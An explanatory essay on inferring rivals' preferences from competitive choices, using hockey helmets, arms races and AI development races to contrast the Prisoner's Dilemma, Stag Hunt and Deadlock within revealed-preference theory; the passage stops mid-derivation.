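# Inferring what rivals want from how they compete when restraint cannot be enforced

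## Why a competitive choice can mislead

Rivals often compete in ways that harm all of them. States pile up arms, fishing fleets empty a shared sea, and companies building artificial intelligence cut safety tests short to release a model first. Many of the people making these decisions say they would gladly hold back if everyone else did. Some of them mean it, while others say it because it is convenient. The difference matters in practice because a treaty or law that binds all the rivals gives the sincere ones what they want and takes something away from the rest.

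Economists usually trust what people choose (their revealed preference) over what they say they want (their stated preference). In a competition, choices can mislead because each rival controls only its own conduct, not the group's, so it never had the option of choosing the outcome it says it wants.

### The hockey helmets

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with an example from professional ice hockey. In 1969 an opponent's stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins on the head, and Schelling quotes what Newsweek wrote soon afterwards about why players still didn't wear helmets. One unnamed player said that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought most of the others felt the same and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear helmets.

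Newsweek gave several reasons why players went without helmets. Many believed a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. Others feared that opponents would ridicule them. Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, put it down simply to vanity. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, vowed to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he did not wear one.

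Later writers mostly kept the motive of competitive disadvantage and dropped the others. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a teaching module, models two teams that each gain an edge by playing without helmets and lose it when the other team does the same. This describes one motive fairly well but suits the others less well. A vain player dislikes the helmet itself, whatever his opponents wear, and may not want a rule at all. A player who fears ridicule dislikes being the exception. A rule would solve his problem by changing what wearing a helmet means, and so what it is worth to him. Schelling illustrated this with baseball, where a batter who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks him timid for wearing one his league requires.

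Some retellings add a vote. According to an October 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, yet in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule requiring helmets. The column gives no date, count or source for any ballot. EconPort assumes that players would vote for a rule but cites no vote either, and Schelling's article has only the unnamed player's guess about his colleagues. A brief search found no record of a ballot, though players may still have held one. A vote on a rule would be far better evidence of what players wanted than their choice to skate without helmets, but the reported ballots are not reliable evidence unless a record of one turns up.

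The surviving evidence is a forecast by Alan Eagleson, head of the players' association, who was campaigning for helmets at the time. Abramson's *Hockey No Game for Sissies*, a newspaper-supplement article of February 1971, quotes his prediction that a rule making helmets compulsory would put nobody at a disadvantage and that the overwhelming majority would accept it without much objection. In the same article, Bobby Orr, whom it calls the greatest player of the day, says a helmet would feel unnatural and restrict him, and Green, by then wearing one over a plate in his skull, says he would like to be rid of it.

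Opposition to mandatory helmets continued after a rule was adopted. In *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, Gray collected press quotations from 1979, including coach Don Cherry's complaint that helmets took away a player's identity and encouraged more stick play. The Hockey News reported that in labour talks in 1994, the players' union resisted the league's push for safety-certified helmets and insisted that each player choose his own equipment. This opposition makes near-unanimous support for a mandatory rule hard to believe, though it does not refute the unnamed player of 1969.

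In August 1979, the National Hockey League announced that anyone who signed his first professional contract after 1 June 1979 had to wear a helmet. Players who had signed earlier could go without one if they also signed a waiver. *Waiving Off Safety* (Hockey Blog in Canada, 2020) reproduces the list of players who signed the waiver, which includes Wayne Gretzky. He never played without a helmet, so signing may have meant little more than keeping the option open. Signing also doesn't show that a player opposed the rule. A player who goes without a helmet to gain an edge would most like to be the only one doing so, but he could still prefer a league in which everyone wore a helmet to one in which nobody did.

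Helmets became common before the league required them, which is hard to explain if playing bareheaded gave a player an advantage whatever the others did. Abramson counted about 20 players, excluding goalkeepers, who wore one in 1971. By the 1978–79 season, 70 per cent of players did, according to a joint statement by the league and the union, and no rule yet required it. Barry's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019) reports that when the league repealed the rule for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, hardly anyone took his helmet off. Greg Smyth of Calgary recalled playing ten games without one before putting it back on, and by 1993–94 Craig MacTavish was the only bareheaded player in the league. Better helmets might explain the earlier rise, and habit might explain why players later kept them on. Still, a practice that continues without enforcement looks more like a convention, which each person follows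 partly because the others do, than like an agreement that holds only when enforced.

### Four outcomes and three games

The same structure recurs wherever rivals can either show restraint (wear the helmet, leave the missile unbuilt, slow the project down) or compete by pressing on. With two actors there are four possible outcomes, and game theorists use a letter for what each is worth to a given actor. Joint restraint is worth R, for reward. Lone competition, in which the actor competes while its rival restrains itself, is worth T, for temptation. Joint competition is worth P, for punishment. Lone restraint, in which the actor restrains itself while its rival competes, is worth S, for the sucker's payoff.

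What an actor wants is the order in which it ranks these outcomes, and three orders matter most.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best choice if the rival restrains | Best choice if the rival competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | Compete | Compete |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Compete |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Compete | Compete |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both showed restraint. The two hockey teams in EconPort's example are in this position.

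The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this game, joint restraint is the best outcome for everyone and nobody wants to cheat on it, but each player risks being the only one to hold back. Schelling describes the same structure without using the name. In his example, a man may prefer to carry a visible weapon if everybody else does, and to go unarmed if the rest are unarmed.

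In Deadlock, the actor prefers joint competition to joint restraint. This preference need not be spiteful. Harold Snepsts, who played nearly all of his 17 hockey seasons without a helmet, said that compulsory helmets and then visors had made the game less safe because players started carrying their sticks higher. Someone who believes that would prefer a league where nobody wears a helmet to one where everyone does, purely for safety.

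A model with two actors and two options is a simplification. Schelling's paper is mostly about larger groups, in which restraint can be worthwhile without being unanimous. He writes k for the smallest number of people who gain by restraining together even if everybody else goes on competing. Sometimes no such number exists. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, for example, no group of whalers gains by restraining, however large it is. The two-actor model reduces the others to a single rival who either restrains or competes, but it is enough to show where the inference from conduct to preference fails.

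### What an observer of a race can see

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for any of them, and they may not reach it. Schelling deliberately wrote of potential equilibria because timing, information and custom also affect where actors end up.

Suppose both sides are competing. An actor considering a change of course compares P, its current payoff, with S, the payoff from restraining alone. P is better than S in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock, so joint competition is an equilibrium in all three games. The comparison does not involve R, the payoff from mutual restraint, even though the argument about sincerity is about R. Competing against a rival who competes is evidence against a ranking that puts S above P, but none of the three games has such a ranking.

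The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. Three possible rankings on each side make nine pairings, and joint competition is an equilibrium in all of them. In four pairings, both sides prefer joint restraint to joint competition; in the other five, at least one side does not. An observer who sees only that both sides compete cannot tell which pairing they are in.

Even a candid statement may reveal only part of what a player wants. If everyone would have worn a helmet under a rule and nobody would have minded, the unnamed player probably ranked joint restraint above joint competition, which excludes Deadlock. If he would have kept his own helmet on when all the others wore theirs freely, he was in a Stag Hunt, which is what his phrase about the other guys suggests. If he would have taken it off to see the puck a little better, he was in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He did not say which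 he would have done, and he would have looked the same on the ice in either case.

### Belief, and what makes restraint hold

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Deadlock an actor does not need to guess what its rival will do, because competing is the better choice either way. In the Stag Hunt everything turns on the guess. Let q be the probability that the actor assigns to its rival's restraint, and suppose that its own choice does not affect that probability. Restraining is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and competing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraining is the better choice only when

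q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

An actor that likes joint restraint best may still compete because it fears restraining alone. Suppose that it values joint restraint at R, competing while its rival restrains at T, mutual competition at P, and restraining alone at S. It restrains if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is greater than (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)], where P − S is the loss from restraining alone and R − T is the gain from joining a rival's restraint. If R is 4, T 3, P 2 and S 1, this threshold is one half. If S is −7 instead, the threshold rises to nine tenths. An actor that is 85 per cent sure its rival will restrain then competes, and its conduct looks the same as that of an actor in Deadlock, which prefers mutual competition to joint restraint.

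Such doubts can reinforce each other, since each side may have good reason to fear that the other is afraid. Schelling describes people stuck at the worse of two equilibria because nobody will switch first without confidence that enough others will follow.

Whether rivals would stop competing if they were confident that the others would hold back depends on the game, and explaining why requires separating enforcement, assurance and verification. Enforcement means penalties or physical limits, imposed from outside, that make breaking a restraint unprofitable. Assurance means good reason to believe that the others are restraining themselves, with or without penalties. Verification means finding out what they are doing, whether by inspecting a missile site or by looking across the rink.

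In a Stag Hunt, assurance is enough. Once each side confidently expects the other to show restraint, neither has a reason to compete, and Schelling calls this kind of choice self-enforcing. Assurance alone does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an actor that is certain of its rival's restraint knows it can get the temptation payoff, T, by competing. For such cases Schelling lists coercion, enforceable contracts, a central decision, or some way to make everyone's choice conditional on everyone else's. An actor in Deadlock wants none of these remedies, though enforcement could still restrain it against its wishes.

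Verification can support both assurance and enforcement, and it is easy to mistake for either. Hockey players can see who is wearing a helmet, yet they went without helmets for decades, so ignorance of what the others were doing was clearly not the obstacle. But if people conceal weapons, nobody knows how many of the others are armed, and Schelling remarks that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can prohibit the weapons. A good check might be enough to end the arming in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would have to come with a penalty, or at least with a rival ready to respond in kind.

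The three games call for different remedies, but the race looks the same from outside in all of them, so telling them apart requires evidence on two comparisons. An actor that prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual competition (P) is not in Deadlock. If it also prefers mutual restraint to competing while its rival holds back (T), it is in a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Competing with a rival who is already competing reveals neither preference, so the evidence has to come from occasions when the rival acts differently or when the actor has a say over what everyone will do.

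## Deciding whose preference is at issue, and over what

Before looking for evidence, an analyst has to specify which option the actor is said to prefer, and over which alternative. A decision to compete reflects a preference among the actor's own actions, but the claim in dispute is about its preference among joint outcomes. Preferences about rules need separate treatment because a rule comes with inspectors, penalties and exceptions, and may not work.

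One actor can hold all these preferences at once and seem to contradict itself. Suppose that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values lone competition at 4, joint restraint at 3, joint competition at 2 and lone restraint at 1. It is asked to vote on a rule that it would obey, but it thinks its rival would obey with a probability of only 0.4. The rule is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 to the player, which is less than the 2 it gets from joint competition, so it votes against. That vote doesn't prove that the player is in Deadlock, because it still prefers joint restraint to joint competition. It is just as easy to mistake support for a rule for a preference for joint restraint. A firm may back a rule because it wants lone competition and expects to evade the rule while its competitors comply.

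### What the ranking takes into account

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarize what he thinks ought to happen and describe what he does. Martins (2007) discusses this complaint in *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*, explaining that people act from several motives and may rank the same options differently depending on the motive.

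The choice of ordering can change the game. If the numbers above are profits, and each actor adds to its own profit a fraction w of its rival's, then joint restraint is worth 3 + 3w, lone competition 4 + w, lone restraint 1 + 4w, and joint competition 2 + 2w. When w is greater than one half, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. An analyst who looked only at profits would still call this a Prisoner's Dilemma and would be puzzled by the actor's restraint. This may happen in laboratory experiments, where people often cooperate in games whose money payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* offers altruism as one possible explanation.

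Game theorists mostly want payoffs to include everything that motivates the player. Ranking outcomes by these payoffs is also the right way to judge sincerity, since an actor who says it would prefer everyone to hold back normally means all things considered. A company may earn more in a race that its directors sincerely wish would stop, or it may stand to gain from a truce that its founder, who wants to be first, would hate.

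### Reading payoffs from choices

Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938 with consumers in mind. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that economists had come to think utility unmeasurable, and that Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. The method requires consistency. Someone who takes a pear from a bowl that also holds an apple should not take the apple from another bowl that holds both. If a shopper's choices pass such tests, an economist can write down a ranking that reproduces them. The shopper has all the fruit in front of him, and nobody else's decision changes what he takes home.

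Ken Binmore, a game theorist, applies the idea to games, where other people's decisions do matter. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes him before disagreeing. Binmore fills in the payoffs of a player called Adam by asking what Adam would do if he knew the move of the other player, Eve. If Adam would compete against an Eve who restrains, Binmore writes a larger number for T than for R. If Adam would compete against an Eve who competes, he writes a larger number for P than for S. If both are true, Adam's choice does not depend on Eve's, so consistency requires him to compete when he doesn't know her move either. On this view it makes no sense to say that Adam competes because his payoff is larger, since the payoff is larger only because he would compete. The view also implies that a player who restrains was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

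Binmore's two questions establish that T is above R and that P is above S. Both rankings hold in Deadlock too. A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires R (joint restraint) to be above P (joint competition), and neither question establishes that. So even if competing does follow by definition, it follows whether or not the player prefers joint restraint to joint competition.

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a rational player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma competes. But his argument takes the payoffs as given and assumes that the player maximises them, so the payoffs cannot also be derived from the player's choice in the game. An observer sees only the outcome the players reach, and no player gets to choose among all four possible outcomes.

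Lehtinen also points out that Binmore changes the game by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move, since Adam doesn't know it when he chooses. If analysts may do that, Lehtinen argues, they may equally ask Adam to choose between joint restraint and joint competition, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma he would choose joint restraint. Lehtinen intends this as a reductio ad absurdum, to show that neither question belongs in the analysis of play. But the second question is the right one to ask when judging Adam's sincerity.

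A small game of Lehtinen's shows how inferring preferences from choices can go badly wrong. The first player moves left or right, and the second player then picks the outcome. Moving right leads to either the first player's favourite outcome, worth 3 to him, or one worth nothing. Moving left leads to either an outcome worth 2 or one worth nothing. The first player knows that his opponent would pick the outcome worth nothing on the right and the one worth 2 on the left, so he goes left. An observer who treated this move as a revealed preference would conclude that he prefers the outcome worth 2 to the one worth 3. An observer could similarly misread a government that turns down a proposal for mutual restraint because it expects the other side to exploit it.

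Lehtinen reports an example from Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, in which even changing the game would not let us infer a preference from choices. Mr Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not, and he would much rather she accepted than refused. He could never choose between those two outcomes, because the answer is hers to give. Hausman's *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015) makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates. His earlier paper, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether.

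Binmore interprets payoffs as what players would choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly, and Lehtinen accepts payoffs in this hypothetical sense. But nobody has made the offer, so an analyst cannot use this interpretation to find out what the players prefer.

### The comparison that no move reveals

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) distinguishes behavioural preferences from mental preferences, which economists usually treat as the same. Behavioural preferences are a ranking that reproduces a person's choices. Mental preferences are the person's attitudes towards the alternatives, including those the person does not control. The two can differ even when behaviour is perfectly orderly. In one of the paper's examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates and chooses A's only because it is on top. An observer mistakenly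 concludes that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate.

An example from game theory resembles the problem of restraint. Two players each choose a or b. Both like it best when both choose a, next best when both choose b, and least when their choices differ. The first player's moves can reveal that he prefers a when the second player chooses a, and b when the second player chooses b. But they cannot reveal that he prefers both choosing a to both choosing b, because moving between those outcomes requires the second player to change his choice too. Yet this preference is why both choosing b is a bad outcome for both players.

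By Rubinstein and Salant's argument, the claim that both sides would be better off with joint restraint is partly a claim about mental preferences. They consider the objection that everyone would support a move to the better outcome, and that this support would be behaviour. They reply that such a move usually requires other people to change what they do, so it may not correspond to any choice the person faces. That is true within the race itself, but someone voting on a league rule or negotiating a treaty has some say over what everybody does.

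### Thoma's defence

Critics of revealed preference theory, which still has able defenders, point out that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. It would be a mistake to infer that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and the inference would be a poor guide to what Sam will do next. The Stag Hunt player also acts on a belief, competing because he is only 85 per cent sure of his rival.

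Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this objection proves less than the critics suppose. Economists must describe a person's options in a way that fits the person's beliefs, which she calls a limited mentalism about options, but they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in choices. As Beck reports her proposal, the description of an option should agree with what the agent believes about it and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Sam's choice can then be described as a choice of "what looks like avocado cream" without a theory of Sam's motives.

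Beck objects that the second condition brings motives back in. The obvious reason a feature changes someone's choice is that the person cares about it, so knowing which features to include requires already knowing something about preferences. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma argues that economists should instead first describe options in whatever detail best captures the choices, then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She says that one description may not serve both purposes.

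Her conditions have an odd result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player there competes whether he believes his rival is restraining or competing. Because the rival's conduct never changes his choice within the race, the second condition does not require the description of his options to mention it. This leaves only a preference for competing over restraining. The distinction between joint and lone competition is lost, and the question of sincerity no longer arises. Both return only if the analyst also counts choices outside the race, such as a treaty that would bind both sides, because there the rival's conduct does affect what the player would choose.

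The philosophical dispute over what preferences are therefore matters less here than it might seem, because on either view an actor's decision to race doesn't settle whether it prefers joint restraint. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, regard preferences as real phenomena on a par with electrons, so they would say that the actor's preference for joint restraint exists whether or not it ever gets a chance to act on it. Thoma would say that the preference is a matter of what the actor chooses or would choose.

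### Restraint can mislead too

Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to make the converse argument against revealed preference. Suppose that two players both have the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking of outcomes, T, R, P, S, but grew up with a moral code that tells them to behave as if they liked joint restraint best, so both restrain. An observer who infers preferences from choices will wrongly credit them with the Stag Hunt ranking (Sen called that game the assurance game). By their real preferences, both players do better than two players without the code would, each getting 3 instead of 2 with the payoffs used above. Peacock's *Conclusion* notes that Sen stressed this benefit of cooperating by following a moral rule.

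Binmore would answer that players who hold back have shown that they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a consistent rule for filling in payoffs, but it discards what a policymaker needs to know, which is why the players held back. If both have Stag Hunt preferences, assurance that the other will hold back is enough to keep each from racing. If they hold back only because of a code, a change of leadership or the arrival of a colleague who never learned it may be enough to start the race, even while each side still trusts the other.

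Binmore himself supplies some evidence that the difference is real. In a passage quoted by Lehtinen, he says that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but that their behaviour changes markedly as they gain experience. He therefore doubts that they have a lasting concern for others' welfare, and suggests that they may be unconsciously following a social norm better suited to repeated dealings. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is as psychological a hypothesis as concern for others, and no easier to observe. This objection is fair and weakens Binmore's claim to do without psychology, but it doesn't support the idea that one act of restraint reveals a stable liking for joint restraint.

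### When the actor is a firm or a state

So far the actor has been a single person with a single ranking. But firms and states decide through boards, cabinets and parliaments, whose members may want different things. Owners may care mainly about returns, staff about the harm the product could do, and a chief executive about coming first. Whatever conduct fails to reveal about a person, it also fails to reveal about a company. This limits a behavioural reading of the company's preferences, which otherwise looks attractive because a company has no mind to look into and its conduct is public.

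A board of five directors that decides by majority might have two directors with the Stag Hunt ranking, one with the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking and two with the Deadlock ranking. Three of the five prefer lone competition to joint restraint, and a different three prefer joint restraint to joint competition. All five prefer joint competition to lone restraint. The board as a whole therefore has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking (T, R, P, S), although only one director does. If a third Deadlock director replaces one of the Stag Hunt directors, the majority prefers joint competition to joint restraint, and the board's ranking becomes Deadlock. If the company's rival is competing, the board would vote unanimously to compete both before and after the replacement, so nobody outside would notice the change.

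A chief executive who says "the company would prefer that everyone held back" may be describing their own preference but not the board's. It helps to know who could commit the actor to joint restraint, and how those people rank it against joint competition. They are not always the people who speak for the actor or decide to race. An American president can order a weapon and sign a treaty giving it up, but ratifying the treaty takes the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Where several people can each block an agreement, the least willing may decide the outcome, whatever the majority prefers.

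Finding out how the members rank the outcomes is harder when they hide their views. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of what others will think. Suppose five ministers all privately favour joint restraint. Two of them will say so in cabinet only after one other minister has, and the remaining three will wait until two, three and four others have spoken, respectively. Nobody speaks, and the minutes record unanimous support for the race. If one of the first two then becomes willing to speak up alone, the others follow in turn until all five have declared for restraint, though no one's opinion of it has changed. Kuran used this kind of mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

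The pressure can also work in the other direction. In an organisation that prides itself on caution, members who would like to race may talk of restraint because their colleagues expect it, so a statement they all approve could overstate how many would vote for a binding rule. A secret ballot helps with both problems, but it does not settle who should be polled. Even an honest ballot of a company's engineers would not show how its directors would vote.

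## What one competitive choice rules out

Suppose an analyst has decided whose preference to infer and then sees that actor compete once. What the analyst can infer depends on whether the actor thought its choice would influence its rival's. In the simplest case, the actor expects no influence and thinks the rival will show restraint with probability p, whatever the actor does.

Subtracting the average payoff of restraint from that of competing gives the gain from competing:

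p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

Each bracket compares two outcomes in which the rival does the same thing. T − R is what the actor gains by competing against a rival that restrains itself, and P − S is what it gains by competing against a rival that competes. An actor prefers joint restraint to joint competition if R − P is positive, but R − P compares outcomes in which the rival acts differently, and it does not appear in the formula.

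*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows an actor reasoning this way. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis objects that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this strongly biased the analysis. The omission would have been harmless if Russia was certain to build, because then only P (both build) and S (only Russia builds) mattered. If Russia might have held back, Nicholson needed to compare T (only Britain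 builds) with R (neither builds). He did not need to ask in either case whether Britain would rather have no railways or two.

If an actor is always better off when its rival restrains itself, so that T is above P and R is above S, there are six possible rankings of the four outcomes. In two of them (R, T, S, P and R, S, T, P), restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so an actor that competes has neither ranking. The other four are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Deadlock and Chicken. In Chicken, ranked T, R, S, P, joint competition is the worst outcome, so competing also rules out this ranking if the actor knew that its rival was competing.

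All three excluded rankings put joint restraint above joint competition, so an observer who first thought the six rankings equally likely should raise the probability of Deadlock from one in six to one in three. But actors with the excluded rankings would hold back even against a rival that competes. Someone who says "we would hold back if they did" is not claiming to be that kind of actor, and the competitive choice does not change the odds between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock.

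### Two actors that always choose alike

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, both brackets in the formula equal 1, so the gain from competing is 1 at every p. Subtracting 1.5 from T and R, the two payoffs in which the rival restrains, turns the game into Deadlock without changing the gain.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Gain from competing | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 at every p | 1 |
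| Deadlock | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 at every p | −0.5 |

The subtraction changes how much the actor cares about what its rival does. R − P equals (R − S) − (P − S), which is the value to the actor of its rival's restraint, minus what the actor loses by restraining itself. Both actors in the table lose 1 through their own restraint, but the rival's restraint is worth 2 to the actor in the Prisoner's Dilemma and only 0.5 to the actor in Deadlock. For example, two governments might lose equally by giving up a missile programme, but the first fears its rival's missiles, while the second trusts its defences and is barely concerned about them. Both build missiles, but only the first would gain from a treaty that stopped its own programme and its rival's.

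Game theorists call two games best-response equivalent if, for every belief a player might hold about the others' choices, the same choices are best in both. Morris and Ui (2003) work out when this holds in *Best Response Equivalence*. It is enough for each player's payoffs in one game to be a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus an amount that depends only on what the opponents do. The 1.5 is such an amount, since the actor loses it whenever the rival restrains, whichever option the actor picks.

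Tewolde (2021) proves a converse in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. If each new payoff can depend only on the old payoff for the same player and outcome, then rescalings and additions of this kind are the only changes that preserve best responses in every game. In particular games, other changes preserve them too. Morris and Ui show that where one option is better whatever the opponents do, the sizes of the payoff differences do not matter. So when there are only two options, every actor in a Prisoner's Dilemma has the same best responses as every actor in Deadlock, whatever their exact payoffs. Even an observer who could see what each would do at every value of p could not tell them apart.

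Whether the race is a misfortune depends on the part of the payoffs that does not affect a player's choice. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls this part the nonstrategic component. It is the average of each player's payoffs over that player's own options, with the others' conduct held fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the average is 3.5 when the rival restrains and 1.5 when it competes, and each option lies half a point above or below its average. Subtracting 1.5 from T and R lowers the first average to 2, but each option still lies half a point from its average.

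Candogan and colleagues prove that the nonstrategic component has no effect on which outcomes are equilibria, but can completely change how good those equilibria are. For any game, they can construct another that differs only in this component and whose equilibria (leaving aside those in which players randomise) are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes, those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting 3 from T and R for both players, instead of 1.5, does this. The payoffs become T = 1, R = 0, P = 2 and S = 1, so joint competition is now the best outcome for both. An actor with these payoffs would want its rival to compete, which is odd but possible, since a general may need an enemy build-up to justify his own budget.

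R and P both appear in the formula, so a change in either can change the choice. Jervis lists larger gains from mutual cooperation among the conditions that make cooperation more likely, and if R alone rises, the gain from competing falls because T − R falls. At p = 1/2, the gain equals half of (T − S) − (R − P), so an actor that competes shows that R − P is smaller than T − S. An analyst who already knew T and S could treat T − S as a ceiling on R − P, but the ceiling would be too high to be useful. T and S are the best and worst outcomes in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, so no other gap can be as large.

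### People in experiments do respond to the joint gain

In the laboratory, the joint gain from restraint seems to affect what people choose. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants, who played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money and learned nothing about each other's choices until the end. The most robust finding was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection.

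They measured this gain as a ratio, (R − P)/R, so most of their comparisons also change T − R or P − S, which a clean test of the formula would hold fixed. Two of their games come close to such a test. In one, T, R, P and S were 600, 500, 200 and 20; in the other, they were 600, 500, 400 and 180. T − R is 100 in both, and P − S rises only from 180 to 220, but R − P falls from 300 to 100. Cooperation fell from 45 to 38 per cent among students at Nottingham, from 60 to 50 per cent among online workers who played all eight games in the set, and from 64 to 47 per cent among online workers who played only one.

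Concern for the other player could explain this. Suppose a participant thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and values the other's money at 0.4 of his own. In the game with the larger joint gain, defecting raises his expected earnings by 140 and lowers the other player's by 440. He counts that loss as 176, so he cooperates. In the game with the smaller joint gain, defecting earns him 160 and costs the other player 260, which he counts as 104, so he defects. The formula describes him correctly if the payoffs include everything he cares about. Beliefs may also have contributed, since participants expected others to cooperate more when the joint gain was larger. After Gächter and colleagues controlled for those beliefs, the effect was smaller, and in one of the three main samples no longer statistically significant.

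Even if this result is taken at face value, a single choice is only weak evidence of which game a player faces. Of the online workers who played a single game, 53 per cent defected in the game with the smaller joint gain and 36 per cent in the game with the larger one. An observer who initially thinks the two games equally likely and then sees a worker defect should put the probability of the smaller gain at about 60 per cent. Both games were Prisoner's Dilemmas in their monetary payoffs, so the comparison does not show how often people in Deadlock would have cooperated. If concern for the other player explains the difference, the difference should be smaller between rivals who care little about each other's losses.

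### How fear changes the choice

In a Stag Hunt, the choice depends on p. When S is lower, an actor must be more confident that its rival will restrain itself before it does the same. In the earlier example, lowering S from 1 to −5 raises the threshold for p from 1/2 to 7/8, even though the actor values joint restraint just as much as before.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, a low S in these terms, most strongly drives the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to make itself safer leave others less safe. He writes that a hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he really likes venison and trusts his companions. He describes the American debate over the hydrogen bomb similarly. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought that if the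 Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two sides could have agreed about what the Soviet Union would probably do, and about how good a world without the weapon would be, and still have disagreed about building it because they disagreed about S.

Explanations of arms races can easily confuse fear with temptation. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and use the Cold War build-up as an example. According to the slides, the best strategy for both superpowers was to keep building weapons because neither could be sure that the other had stopped. But with those payoffs, a superpower that was certain of its rival's restraint (p = 1) would still gain 1 by building. The slides' explanation fits the Stag Hunt, where enough confidence in the rival's restraint would have stopped the build-up.

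An analyst who knew that an actor was in a Stag Hunt, and knew the actor's payoffs, could infer from a competitive choice that the actor's p was below the threshold. Without knowing the payoffs, the analyst cannot tell deep distrust from moderate distrust combined with a strong fear of being exploited. The choice also does not show how badly the actor wants a truce. Adding 100 to both R and T makes joint restraint much better than joint competition, but the actor still competes at the same values of p.

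### When the rival's conduct depends on the actor's

So far the actor has taken the rival's conduct as given. Often it has some influence. A rival may be racing only because the actor is, and may stop if the actor stops. Suppose the rival matches restraint with probability m and always answers competition with competition. Restraint is then worth mR + (1 − m)S, and competing is worth P. Restraint is the better choice when

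m(R − P) > (1 − m)(P − S).

The calculation now depends on R − P and no longer on T, because the actor can no longer compete while its rival shows restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, restraint is worth 3m + (1 − m), or 1 + 2m, and competing is worth 2, so the actor should show restraint if m is above 1/2 and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. In the Deadlock example, restraint is worth 1 + 0.5m, which is less than 2 even if the rival is certain to match it. At m = 3/4, the actor in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore shows restraint and the one in Deadlock competes, although both made the same choice when they took the rival's conduct as given.

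The influence need not be this strong. Let the rival restrain with probability m if the actor restrains and with probability n if it competes. The gain from competing is then

n(T − R) + (1 − n)(P − S) − (m − n)(R − S).

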